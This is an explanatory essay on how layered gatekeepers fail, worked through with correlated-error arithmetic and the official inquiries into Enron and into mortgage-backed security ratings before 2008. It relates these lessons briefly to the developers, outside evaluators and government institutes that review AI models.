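# Gatekeeper failure under layered review, from Enron and credit ratings to AI safety testing

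## What gatekeepers do and how several can fail at once

A gatekeeper is an outside party whose approval or opinion other people rely on, and who can prevent harm by withholding it. The term comes from company law, where it refers to the auditors, lawyers, securities analysts and credit rating agencies that investors rely on when they buy a company's shares and bonds. Most large transactions involve several gatekeepers. In a layered review, several bodies check the same product or company, at once or in turn, so that one may catch a fault that another overlooks. Yet at the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in 2001, and again in the mortgage market before 2008, whole sets of gatekeepers let the same faults through. Similar layers are now forming around advanced AI, so the question of when layers help and when they weaken one another applies there too.

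The definition draws on two accounts of the gatekeeper's role. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented, although they were neither its main perpetrators nor its main beneficiaries. Kraakman called this liability "gatekeeper liability" when it falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. This account centers on the power to veto. If a company cannot sell its shares without an auditor's signature, the auditor can stop the sale by declining to sign.

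Coffee (2002), in *Understanding Enron*, instead emphasizes credibility, describing gatekeepers as "reputational intermediaries", professionals who pledge their reputation to vouch for information that investors cannot easily verify. An auditor with many clients stands to lose most of its business if investors learn that it vouched for a false statement, so they tend to believe the auditor even when they would doubt the company's own word. Gutter (2011) explains in *Whistleblowers Under the Dodd-Frank Act and Their Impact on Gatekeepers* that investors who cannot tell sound securities from unsound ones will offer a low price for all of them, so a credible outside opinion allows a sound company to sell its securities for more.

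The two accounts cover slightly different people. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, notes that Coffee's definition is narrower than the one many other scholars use. A lawyer can stop a deal by withholding paperwork it needs, without publicly vouching for anything, while an analyst who recommends a share vouches for it but has no veto. Partnoy also disputes the reassuring version of the reputation argument, arguing that a profit-seeking gatekeeper may rationally run down its reputation, like any other asset, whenever the gain exceeds the cost.

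In *Gatekeeper Failures*, Fox (2008) counts a gatekeeper as failing when it verifies a statement that it knows, or with reasonable effort could know, to be false or misleading. By this test, a gatekeeper can miss a fraud without failing. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, Partnoy cites the managers of Aurora Foods, who allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the auditors' accounting software and creating another set of books. Any gatekeeper would have had to spend a great deal to uncover this deception.

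### What an auditor, a rating agency and a regulator each check

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. The auditor examines the evidence behind them and gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. Its general standard, *AS 1000* (2024), requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high level of assurance short of certainty, that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The auditor must also start without assuming that managers are either honest or dishonest.

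A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, usually giving a letter grade from AAA at the top to D for default. In *The ABCs of Credit Ratings*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns investors that a rating is a prediction based on the agency's own models and assumptions, not a guarantee. A rating does not cover other risks, such as a fall in the market, or whether a bond's price is fair.

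A securities regulator makes and enforces the rules on what companies must disclose. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), staff review a selection of filings for compliance with disclosure and accounting rules, but they do not judge the merits of a transaction, and their review does not guarantee that a disclosure is complete or accurate. The SEC also registers and examines the larger rating agencies, but the law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

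An auditor examines a company's financial statements, a rating agency makes a forecast that may draw on past financial results, and a regulator may not have opened the company's filing. An investor who sees audited accounts, a AAA rating and a regulatory filing may still count these as three checks on the same risk.

### A calculation with three checkers

Suppose three careful checkers examine the same product, and each misses 20% of serious faults. A fault gets through only if all three miss it. How often that happens depends almost entirely on how correlated their errors are.

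| Situation | Calculation | Serious faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One careful checker | 0.2 | 20% |
| Three careful checkers who err independently | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.8% |
| Three checkers who all trust the same false document | 0.2 | 20% |
| Three checkers who each relax until they miss 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 21.6% |

Checkers err independently when one checker's miss doesn't make another's more likely. Then two extra checkers cut the faults that get through from 200 in every thousand to eight, which is why layered review appeals to people who must guard against a rare disaster. But if all the misses come from one false document, the two extra approvals add nothing, although they look like confirmation to an outsider. If each checker relaxes far enough, the public pays for three checkers and ends up slightly worse off than with one careful checker.

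Real cases will often fall between these extremes. Suppose three checkers still miss 20% of faults each, but a quarter of those misses, five faults in every hundred, occur because all three rely on the same misleading document. Those five faults always get through, and the remaining faults add only about 0.4 percentage points. The total is 5.4%, nearly seven times the figure for independent checkers. Adding more checkers who rely on the same document cannot bring it below 5%.

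Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about technical methods for keeping AI systems safe. If ten methods each fail one time in ten, they will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if their failures coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that cause one to fail would cause others to fail too. Their comparison covers ways of building and training AI systems, not safety evaluations, so it gives no estimate for the organisations that review AI.

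The example of the relaxed checkers assumes how much they relax. Three checkers do worse than one careful colleague only when each misses more than about 58% of faults. If they relax until each misses 40%, twice the original rate, 6.4% of faults get through, and the layers are still well worth having. A dispute about guards at nuclear sites concerned the same question. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could reduce security. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result came from the arithmetic chosen. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, protection rises well above the peak in Sagan's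 illustration and never collapses. If the reduction is 5%, protection climbs to almost 100%. Bunn added that a larger force can also make guards more willing to fight, since some guards said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of repelling. No public data settled how strong any of these effects were. How much checkers relax has to be observed, and economic models can at most indicate when to expect it.

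### Four ways in which layers fail

**Less effort.** A checker may free-ride, putting in less effort because other checkers' work also protects against the loss. Checkers may also rely on each other, each treating another's approval as a reason to check less. A bank may skim a company's accounts because an auditor has signed them, while the auditor is reassured by the bank's willingness to lend. Some reliance is sensible, since a bank can hardly repeat every audit. It becomes dangerous when it is circular and nobody has done the work that all the approvals depend on.

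**Shared evidence.** When several checkers rely on the same source, one error can mislead them all, even if they are diligent and honest. The false books that deceived Aurora Foods' auditors could also have deceived a bank and a rating agency if they had asked the company for figures. Studying those figures for longer may not expose the error, but comparing them with an outside source, such as a customer's own record of a payment, might. A shared belief can also mislead several checkers at once. Rating agencies gave AAA grades to mortgage securities and later downgraded many of them. A frequent defence, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), is that the agencies, like a number of respected market observers, expected house prices to keep rising.

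**Leniency towards a paying client.** Under the issuer-pays model, the company that needs a rating or an audit chooses and pays the checker. Boatright (2015), in *Reluctant Guardians*, observes that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist primarily to provide services for a fee, not specifically to detect misconduct. In principle they work for investors, but investors are scattered and managers do the hiring and firing, so, in Fox's summary of Coffee's argument, "the watchdogs have become the pets of those who feed them". A lenient checker, unlike a lazy one, may find the fault and approve the product anyway. Adding another checker on the same terms adds another party with the same reason to approve. Changing who pays does not remove every conflict, because investors who pay for ratings may want them high or low, depending on what they hold.

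After several gatekeepers fail, it can be hard to tell whether they were lenient or relied on the same evidence. Critics of the rating agencies blame the issuer-pays model for grades that defenders attribute to a shared belief about house prices. The Congressional Research Service notes that corporate bond ratings reportedly did not have the same problems. Issuers typically pay for those ratings too, so payment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

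**A gap in scope.** Checkers may each do their own job properly and still miss a fault that none of them was assigned to examine. *Multiple Gatekeepers* (Tuch, 2010) criticised earlier legal theory for imagining either a single gatekeeper or several who could each stop a fraud alone. In practice, gatekeepers often depend on one another to stop it. A lawyer may know of a side agreement and an accountant may know how the books record the main contract, but only someone who knows both can see that the accounts are misleading. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) proposed encouraging gatekeepers on the same transaction to collaborate, because they may suspect nothing until they pool what they know. However, checkers who pool their information also share its errors, so closing a gap in scope can create a problem of shared evidence.

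Outsiders may not notice such a gap because they assume a check covered more than it did. The SEC never approves offerings, for example, but it has warned investors about promoters of initial coin offerings (sales of digital tokens to raise money) who allegedly presented SEC forms and filings as a sign of approval.

### The layers of AI review and the evidence that bears on them

In company review, an AI developer tests its own model, assesses the model's risks, and reports the results at release in a document called a system card. Third-party evaluators are private or non-profit organizations outside the company that test its models or review its safety claims. Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test AI models. Company review is a layer but not a gatekeeper, because the developer is not an outside party.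 The closest equivalent to company review in finance is the accounts that managers prepare and an auditor then examines.

Most of the evidence on how layers of review work comes from other fields. Official inquiries into Enron and mortgage ratings reconstruct who relied on whom, but they cover only failures, because frauds that auditors stop don't lead to inquiries. Economic models show when a checker would relax. Laboratory and hospital studies of double-checking observe people at work, usually on tasks much smaller than an audit. Archival studies compare companies that have two audit firms with companies that have one, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Other research tests what happens when someone other than the client chooses or pays the checker, how much a gatekeeper loses when its reputation is damaged, and what the reforms after Enron and 2008 changed. The direct record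 on AI is short and consists largely of system cards, evaluators' reports, published agreements and rules, and a few cases in which a review caught or missed a problem.

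## The official inquiries into Enron

Enron began as a natural gas pipeline company, but by 2000 most of its revenue came from trading energy. When it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, it was the largest US company ever to do so. Two of the inquiries that followed bear most directly on how its gatekeepers relied on one another. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examined Enron's dealings with partnerships managed by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and his subordinates. All three investigators sat on Enron's board. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, examined why none of the outside monitors, including the auditor, the analysts, the rating agencies and the SEC, had raised the alarm in time.

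### What Enron hid

A company normally has to include the debts of any business it controls in its own accounts. Enron avoided this by using special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for one task, such as holding a single asset. Powers and colleagues explain that Enron could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it, invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk. An entity with $100 million in assets could therefore borrow $97 million against $3 million of outside money, and none of the borrowing would appear among Enron's debts.

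Some of Enron's entities failed even this lenient test. An Enron employee who reported to Fastow managed one of them, Chewco. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and for one of Fastow's partnerships. The correction added between $561 million and $711 million to Enron's reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000, and cut its reported profit over those four years by $508 million, or about a fifth.

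Other entities concealed losses. Enron owned stakes in various businesses and told investors it had hedged them, meaning that someone else had agreed to pay if the stakes lost value. But the other party was an entity in which only Enron had a substantial economic interest, and it relied on Enron's own shares to pay what it owed, so Enron had in effect insured itself. Powers and colleagues believed these arrangements inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001. Fastow personally made at least $30 million from the partnerships. Senate investigators later estimated that Enron had also recorded $7 billion to $8 billion of loans as commodity trades.

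### The auditor and the board

Arthur Andersen audited Enron's accounts, and most of the other checkers relied on its sign-off. Andersen in turn relied on Enron. In autumn 2001, Andersen partners told Enron's lawyers that for some partnership deals they had to accept Enron's own statement of the business purpose and its valuation of the assets. Whether a deal was genuine often depended on those two things.

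Andersen also had reasons to be lenient. According to the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, it earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Powers and colleagues found that it had billed $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and Fastow partnership deals, so it was auditing transactions it had helped to design. Andersen signed the accounts even though it had warned the board that some of the deals involved "high-risk accounting" and its own yearly assessment of Enron as a client had mentioned "form over substance transactions". A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

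The Senate staff counted company directors among the watchdogs, though they are not outsiders as auditors are, because directors sign the annual report and answer to shareholders. The law allows directors to rely reasonably on experts. In 1999 Enron's board twice waived its code of ethics so that Fastow could run partnerships that traded with Enron. It also set safeguards, including a review of each deal by Enron's chief accounting and risk officers and a yearly review by the board's audit committee. The directors later argued that managers had misled them, but a Senate subcommittee that interviewed 13 former directors found that they had known much about the risky accounting and had still taken management's word. The board and its committees met about five times a year and spent less than an hour on even the most complicated deals. Each director received pay worth about $350,000 in 2000,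 more than twice the national average.

### Lawyers who agreed not to question the auditor

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the accounting for the partnerships was improper. Enron asked its regular outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to investigate. The firm was already commenting on Enron's financial disclosures before publication, usually at short notice. *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reproduces the letter of October 15, 2001, that contains the firm's findings.

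The law firm and Enron's general counsel agreed at the start that the inquiry "would not involve the second guessing" of Andersen's accounting advice. The lawyers would not analyse every deal, and they interviewed only current Enron employees and two Andersen partners. They still treated Andersen's approval as evidence that the accounting was sound, writing that Enron "may also take comfort from AA's audit opinion".

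One of Watkins's allegations could have broken this circle. She had heard that Fastow and Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's chief executive until that August, had a handshake agreement that Fastow's partnerships would never lose money on a deal with Enron. Andersen told the lawyers that such a promise would change its view of the accounting, because the outside investors' money would no longer be at risk. The lawyers asked Fastow, who denied it, and Enron's chief accounting officer, who had seen no evidence of it. Watkins had no first-hand knowledge of it. The lawyers concluded that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors, though they warned of "bad cosmetics" if the press took an interest. The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, both connected to one of Fastow's partnerships.

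### The rating agencies, the analysts and the SEC

Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch all rated Enron's debt as investment grade, meaning relatively safe, until November 28, 2001, four days before the bankruptcy. They could see more than other outsiders because the SEC exempted rating agencies from the rule that generally bars companies from giving important information to selected investors before everyone else. The agencies asked Enron how much its trading business earned on its own, a figure that Moody's chief credit officer called "fundamental". Enron replied that it did not have that kind of detail, and the agencies accepted the answer without raising the possibility of withdrawing their ratings.

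At a Senate hearing in March 2002, the committee's chairman asked whether the rating agencies should have asked more questions. Ronald Barone of S&P replied, "we rely on the audited financial statements". He had also relied on what Enron's managers told him, reasoning that it was in their interest to tell S&P the truth. On November 2, 2001, Barone told investors on a public call that S&P had "a great deal of confidence there are no more surprises to come". Under questioning, he conceded that Enron's managers had told S&P they did not know what else was out there. Seventeen days after the call, Enron disclosed that S&P's latest downgrade had triggered an obligation to repay $690 million. S&P had never asked whether Enron had clauses of this kind other than the ones it already knew about.

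Analysts at large Wall Street firms had no comparable access, and at least some admitted they did not understand how Enron made its money. On October 17, 2001, when the *Wall Street Journal* described Fastow's partnerships, all 15 main analysts covering Enron rated its shares a "buy" or "strong buy". Ten still did on November 8, when Enron announced that it would restate more than four years of accounts. One of the 15, Curt Launer of Credit Suisse First Boston, had written on October 19 that the partnerships were "subject to appropriate scrutiny by Enron's board, outside auditors and outside legal counsel". But the board had taken management's word, the lawyers had agreed not to question the auditor, and the auditor had accepted Enron's valuations.

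The analysts probably had another reason for optimism besides reliance, since many of their employers earned large fees from Enron's deals. Staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs describe a Merrill Lynch memorandum indicating that Enron threatened in 1998 to withhold business unless the bank improved its rating of Enron. The analyst responsible left soon afterwards, and the replacement immediately rated the shares a "buy".

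By design, SEC staff checked whether disclosures were complete and understandable, and left auditors to check the numbers. The SEC aimed to review every company's annual report at least once every three years, but in fiscal year 2001 it gave only about 16% of annual reports a full review or a review of the financial statements. It finished reviewing Enron's 1997 report in February 1999, so the next review was not due until 2002. The SEC did not review Enron's reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000.

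An earlier decision shows the same dependence more clearly. In 1992 the SEC's accounting staff agreed not to object if Enron's gas-trading subsidiary recorded the expected profit from a long-term contract as soon as it signed. This method requires a reliable estimate of future prices, but there was often no market price to use for contracts running many years. The staff accepted Enron's assurances that it would use objective data and that its auditors could verify a key part of the calculation. The SEC had no procedure for checking whether either happened. In 2000, profits that Enron expected to earn in later years made up more than half of its $1.41 billion pre-tax profit, and its annual report described the prices behind them as "management's best estimate".

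### Who read footnote 16

According to Graczyk's *Outside law firm probed complaints*, a Vinson & Elkins partner who worked on the inquiry later testified that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip and footnotes in Enron's financial reports. The most important footnote, number 16 in Enron's public accounts for 2000, described in seven paragraphs the company's transactions with an unnamed "Related Party", a set of partnerships controlled by "a senior officer of Enron". Enron added that management believed the terms were reasonable compared with what unrelated parties would have agreed.

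Two of the transactions were large enough to raise questions. Enron recorded about $500 million in revenue from hedges with entities connected to the Related Party, equal to about 35% of its pre-tax profit for the year. It also sold the Related Party "dark fiber", the right to use fiber-optic cables that were not yet ready to carry data, for $100 million and recorded a $67 million profit. Testimony to the Senate committee later showed that the buyer paid so much because Enron had promised to compensate the buyer's investors if the asset lost value. Watkins had heard a similar rumour.

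| Checker | Response to footnote 16 |
|---|---|
| Andersen | Told Vinson & Elkins it was comfortable with the disclosure |
| Vinson & Elkins | Passed on Andersen's view and did not seek a second accounting opinion |
| Moody's and Fitch | Did not understand exactly which deals it described, but believed Enron had disclosed their effect on cash flow elsewhere |
| S&P | Assumed it referred to entities S&P already knew, and did not check |
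| SEC | Did not review the 2000 annual report; its Fort Worth office took a first look only after press reports and Skilling's resignation in August 2001 |

S&P could have tested its assumption with another public document. Before the annual vote, companies send shareholders a proxy statement, which must give further detail on deals with insiders. Enron's proxy statement, filed on March 27, 2001, six days before the annual report, named the partnership as LJM2 and Fastow as its general partner. S&P's analysts told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs staff that they did not read Enron's proxy statements and did not know how the information in them might differ. Barone nevertheless complained to the Senate that Enron had misled S&P by failing to provide information about the LJM partnerships.

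An analyst who had read the proxy statement could have asked why Enron's finance chief was on the other side of so many of its deals. The statement would not have exposed the fraud, because it omitted the promise to protect investors from losses. John Diaz of Moody's, asked about the footnote at the same hearing, agreed that Moody's could have "dug more into" it.

### Two explanations and an outsider who doubted

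Coffee attributes the gatekeepers' failure to changes in their incentives during the 1990s. Their risk of being sued fell after the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that investors could not sue people who merely aided a securities fraud, and Congress made securities lawsuits harder to bring in 1995. Over the same period, audit firms earned more from consulting for the companies they audited, so an auditor who angered a client's managers by refusing to approve doubtful accounts had more to lose.

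The rating agencies offered a different explanation. "This was not a ratings problem. This was a fraud problem," S&P's Barone told the Senate. S&P could not compel testimony and did not employ forensic accountants, and Enron had hidden billions of dollars in loans from it. By this argument, a rating agency can hardly be blamed for believing a lie that a company tells everyone and its auditor approves.

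Both explanations have to account for the Off Wall Street Consulting Group, a small independent research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On May 6, 2001, almost seven months before the bankruptcy, it told its clients to sell Enron. The firm valued the shares at $30 when they were trading at nearly $60. It observed that profit margins in the trading business were shrinking and Enron earned little on the capital it invested. It also objected to Enron's deals with insiders, including an entity that Fastow headed. The firm calculated that the dark fiber sales had added four cents a share to one quarter's earnings, enough for Enron to beat expectations. It worked from public information, without the rating agencies' special access.

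This weakens the agencies' defence. Off Wall Street had not discovered the disguised loans or the secret promises, and outsiders probably could not have discovered some parts of the fraud. But a reader of public filings could see enough to start asking questions, and the agencies had the access and leverage to demand answers. The agencies could more fairly argue that Off Wall Street was judging whether the shares were overpriced, and that a company whose shares are worth half their market price may still be able to repay its bonds.

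Coffee's explanation fits Andersen, which earned $27 million in consulting fees from Enron, and the analysts, who were under similar pressure from their employers' banking business. Off Wall Street sold its research to investors and had less reason to keep Enron happy. The explanation fits the rating agencies less well. The Senate staff thought them largely free of such conflicts, because companies had to obtain ratings whether or not they liked the result. A fall in liability during the 1990s also cannot explain what the agencies did, because an SEC rule had already shielded them from negligence claims over securities offerings by 1982. Low liability throughout may still have contributed.

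The Senate staff suggested another reason for the agencies' lack of curiosity. Most companies are honest, so an agency that accepts audited accounts at face value will usually be right, and it gains little from the extra work needed to catch the exceptions. James Chanos, an investor who began betting against Enron's shares in November 2000, had more to gain from scepticism because he would profit if the shares fell. Chanos met Launer and another leading analyst in early 2001 and recalled one analyst saying, "this is a 'trust me' story". Both analysts confirmed the meeting, but testified that they had based their opinions on Enron's strong core business. Launer also knew of Off Wall Street's objections and considered them easy to answer.

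### How far the inquiries can be trusted

Warnings are easier to find once the outcome is known. Howard Schilit, who ran an independent research firm, told the Senate committee that he had found three pages of warnings in an hour with Enron's financial statements, but he did so in February 2002, after the collapse. An accounting expert whom the committee's staff consulted found Enron's 1997 report "murky" but saw no sign of fraud on its face, even in hindsight. The staff acknowledged that an SEC review of the 2000 report, which Enron filed in April 2001, would probably have come too late to do more than hasten the collapse.

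The inquiries also lacked a comparison group. They did not count how many sound companies had confusing footnotes or dealt with their own executives, so their findings cannot show how many false alarms a stricter checker would have raised. Off Wall Street is famous partly because it was right about Enron, and the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs did not report how often the firm's other recommendations were wrong. The staff accepted that credit ratings are generally right, but a single failure cannot show how often gatekeepers' reliance on one another hides a fraud.

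The investigators also had limited evidence. Powers and his colleagues could not compel outsiders to testify, saw only some of Andersen's working papers, and had no access to the partnerships' files. Fastow declined to answer most or all of their questions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002) lists one of the three, Herbert Winokur, as chairman of the board's finance committee. That committee had approved Enron's plan to do business with LJM2. An Andersen executive quoted in CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) dismissed the inquiry as "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame from the board to others. The Senate staff had no such conflict of interest, but they described their account of the analysts and rating agencies as a broad summary based on hearings and interviews, not an in-depth investigation.

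Telling reliance from complicity is harder still. Much of the evidence about what each checker believed comes from the checkers themselves, who had good reason to say they had trusted someone else. Coffee warned that Enron was becoming "a virtual Rorschach test", in which commentators saw whatever they already believed, and Andersen's conduct can support a reading of either reliance or complicity. In autumn 2001 Andersen told Vinson & Elkins that it was comfortable with the footnotes. But the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron* describes an internal e-mail from February of that year, which suggests that Andersen already had concerns about how Enron was disclosing the partnerships.

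## The inquiries into mortgage ratings before 2008

At Enron, the checkers relied on work that nobody had done. In the US mortgage market a few years later, one firm did examine the mortgages and found many faults, but its results went to the banks that had hired it, not to the rating agencies or investors. Three official inquiries reconstructed how this happened. SEC staff examined Moody's, S&P and Fitch for ten months, and the SEC (2008) released their findings that July. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, heard sworn testimony and reported in January 2011. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used Moody's and S&P as case studies in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), usually called the Levin-Coburn report after the two senators who led the inquiry.

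### How risky loans became AAA securities

A mortgage-backed security gives its owner a share of the payments on a large pool of home loans. A bank buys the loans from lenders, pools them and divides the payments into classes called tranches. Borrowers' payments go first to owners of the top tranche and last to owners of the bottom one, so the bottom tranche takes the first losses. The top tranche can therefore be fairly safe even if many of the loans are not. Rating agencies typically graded the top tranches AAA and the others lower, some at or below BBB, the weakest investment grade.

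Banks had trouble selling the lower tranches. As the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* explains, they pooled BBB and A tranches from many mortgage-backed securities and divided the pool into new tranches, creating a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. The rating agencies rated most of these new tranches AAA, even though the pool consisted largely of tranches with much lower ratings. The banks argued, and the agencies agreed, that if one BBB tranche failed, another was unlikely to fail at the same time.

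### One loan's path to the investor

The Commission traced CMLTI 2006-NC2, a Citigroup security that pooled loans made by New Century. New Century, a California company, was once the second-largest US lender to subprime borrowers, meaning people with weak credit records.

According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*, internal auditors at the lender New Century carried out nine reviews in one year and rated the loan production department "unsatisfactory" in seven of them. The president of the company's lending subsidiary cut the auditors' budget, complaining that they tried to "dictate business practices". New Century also dissolved a separate quality assurance department that had reported severe errors. Many of its loans required little or no documentation, so it largely relied on what those borrowers told it.

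**The bank and its due-diligence firm.** Before buying a pool of mortgages, a bank usually had a sample reviewed by its own staff or an outside firm. Clayton Holdings, the largest of these firms, compared each loan file with the lender's guidelines, any extra limits set by the bank, and lending law. It also checked that the lender's electronic data matched the file. Testifying on Clayton's behalf, Beal (2010, *Testimony of Vicki Beal*) said that clients chose the sample, generally 10% to 20% of the pool. She also said that Clayton did not confirm that the documents in a file were authentic, which meant a convincing forged payslip could pass.

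The rating agencies, which called themselves "an umpire in the market", estimated losses from data they took on trust. The Commission found that they neither reviewed the quality of individual mortgages nor checked that the loans were what the bank said they were.

The SEC let banks register mortgage securities through a fast procedure if the rating agencies had given the securities their highest grades. A bank filed a general prospectus in advance and then a supplement describing each deal. "The elephant in the room is that we didn't review the prospectus supplements," Shelley Parratt, a senior SEC official, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Most CDOs did not go through even this procedure, because banks sold them under an exemption for large institutional buyers.

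Investors saw the rating and the prospectus, which typically warned that a "substantial number" of the loans were exceptions to the lender's guidelines, without saying how many or why. Most of the lower tranches of CMLTI 2006-NC2 went into CDOs. One of these, Kleros Real Estate Funding III, bought part of an A-rated tranche and combined it with tranches from many other securities. At least half of Kleros III's lower tranches then went into other CDOs.

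By this stage, few buyers were assessing the underlying loans. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, told the Commission that the consistency of the ratings had "lulled" him and many investors into comfort. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, said it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' models used the right assumptions.

The chain had also pushed out an older check. In the 1990s, insurers often guaranteed mortgage securities against loss, and they analysed the deals first. Later, CDO managers, whose fees grew with the assets they managed, paid such high prices for the lower tranches that traditional buyers left the market. Mark Adelson, an analyst who watched the change, described the new buyers as "derivatives folks" and mostly not mortgage professionals.

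### What Clayton found

From January 2006 through June 2007, Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans for 23 banks, according to The Daily Beast's *Ratings Agencies Ignored Bad Loans*. Clayton rejected loans that broke the guidelines and lacked a compensating strength, such as a high income. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Graphics* reports that Clayton rejected 28% of the loans and that banks accepted 39% of the rejected loans anyway. Credit Slips' *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad…* (2010) counts 255,802 rejected loans, of which the banks accepted more than 100,000. When a bank waived the problem with a loan, Clayton changed the loan's grade from 3, its failing grade, to "2W".

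The rates varied widely between banks, as these figures from the Commission show.

| Bank | Share of reviewed loans that Clayton rejected | Share of rejected loans that the bank accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% |
| JP Morgan | 27% | 51% |
| Lehman Brothers | 26% | 37% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% |
| UBS | 20% | 33% |
| Whole sample | 28% | 39% |

The small samples probably mattered more than the waivers, which drew the most attention. Suppose a bank buys a pool of 1,000 loans, Clayton reviews a random 100 of them, and the average rejection and waiver rates apply. Clayton rejects 28 loans, and the bank accepts 11 of those and sends back 17. The 900 unreviewed loans contain about 252 more that would have failed the review, so the bank ends up with about 263 of the 280 deficient loans. If it had sent back all 28 rejected loans, it would still have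 bought about 252 deficient ones.

A loan that one buyer rejected could still be sold to another. The lender Fremont Investment & Loan kept putting rejected loans into later pools until buyers had rejected them three times. If each buyer checks a random 10% of loans, a deficient loan has a one in a thousand chance of being checked all three times.

*Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Mehta, 2010) reproduces a hearing at which Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, said that samples had been much larger in the 1980s, closer to 50% or 100%. Kurt Eggert, a law professor, testified that lenders had got the samples reduced by telling banks that if they wanted the loans, they would have to look at fewer of them. Johnson gave the Commission a similar explanation for the waivers, saying that a bank that rejected too many loans risked losing the lender's business to a competitor. Clayton's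 fees came from the banks and did not depend on its findings, but lenders could still limit the review because the banks needed their goodwill.

### Who received the results

Clayton's reports belonged to its clients. The lender also saw the list of problem loans, so it could supply missing papers or argue for a better grade. Beal testified that Clayton knew of no case in which its reports reached investors or rating agencies when banks sold the securities, and of no prospectus that mentioned its work. Banks used the findings to negotiate a lower price for pools with weak loans, which protected the banks but not the investors who then bought the securities.

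Accounts differ on whether the rating agencies turned the information down. Johnson told the Commission that he had shown them some of Clayton's results and offered them a product that tracked loans breaking the guidelines. He said the agencies thought the data were "great" but did not want them. He presumed that using the data would have lowered their ratings and lost them business. HuffPost reported that Clayton, in a letter, called Johnson's claims "inaccurate" but confirmed several meetings with the agencies in 2006 and 2007. The agencies therefore knew that Clayton was reviewing loans, but the explanation of why they declined its data is Johnson's inference.

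### How to read the 28% and the 39%

Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010) reported Clayton's complaint that industry analysts had misinterpreted its reports. Beal explained that a loan's grade did not establish whether the loan was good or bad. A loan could fail for a severe breach, such as an appraisal that did not support the value of the house, or for a trivial one, such as a credit score of 640 where the guidelines required 650. A loan could also pass by meeting the guidelines of a reckless lender.

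A high waiver rate can even result from caution. If a bank adds strict limits, Clayton will reject more loans, and the bank may reasonably accept many of them after a closer look. Moody's wrote to the Commission that a strict institution with many waivers could have a safer pool than a lax one with none. Deutsche Bank may be an example. According to Beal's answers in the transcript that Mehta reproduces, the bank did not let Clayton decide whether a loan's strengths compensated for a breach. It had Clayton fail more of these loans so that its own staff could look at them. Its 50% waiver rate therefore includes loans that Clayton might have passed for another client.

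The largest figure from the hearings is also the least well supported. HuffPost reported that Beal, under questioning, accepted that banks might have waived in as many as a million rejected loans, because Clayton had reviewed only about a tenth of the loans they were buying. But nobody had reviewed the other nine-tenths, so there were no rejections to waive. If a bank had picked its riskiest loans for review, as some did, the rest of the pool would have been better than the sample. Clayton usually did not know whether a bank had chosen its sample this way.

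These objections rule out treating 28% as the share of bad loans or ranking the banks by their waivers, but they do not excuse what the banks told investors. Many prospectuses indicated that the loans either met the guidelines or had compensating strengths, while the banks held reports listing loans that did neither. With those reports, investors could have asked how serious the breaches were.

### Inside the rating agencies

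The SEC's examiners found that none of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. The number and complexity of deals had grown sharply since 2002, and some agencies struggled to keep up. The agencies did not always record why they had departed from their models, and they appear to have monitored existing ratings less rigorously than they assigned new ones. The SEC's chairman, Cox (2008), said in *Statement at News Conference Announcing Release of Examination Report* that short-staffed agencies "often cut corners".

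The SEC's only comment on the verification of loan data in its public summary was that the agencies were adopting new practices for the information they received. Beal described some of these practices in 2010. The agencies had begun to call for independent reviews of loan samples, which they could have done before the crash, and in a few recent deals they had read the findings before issuing a rating.

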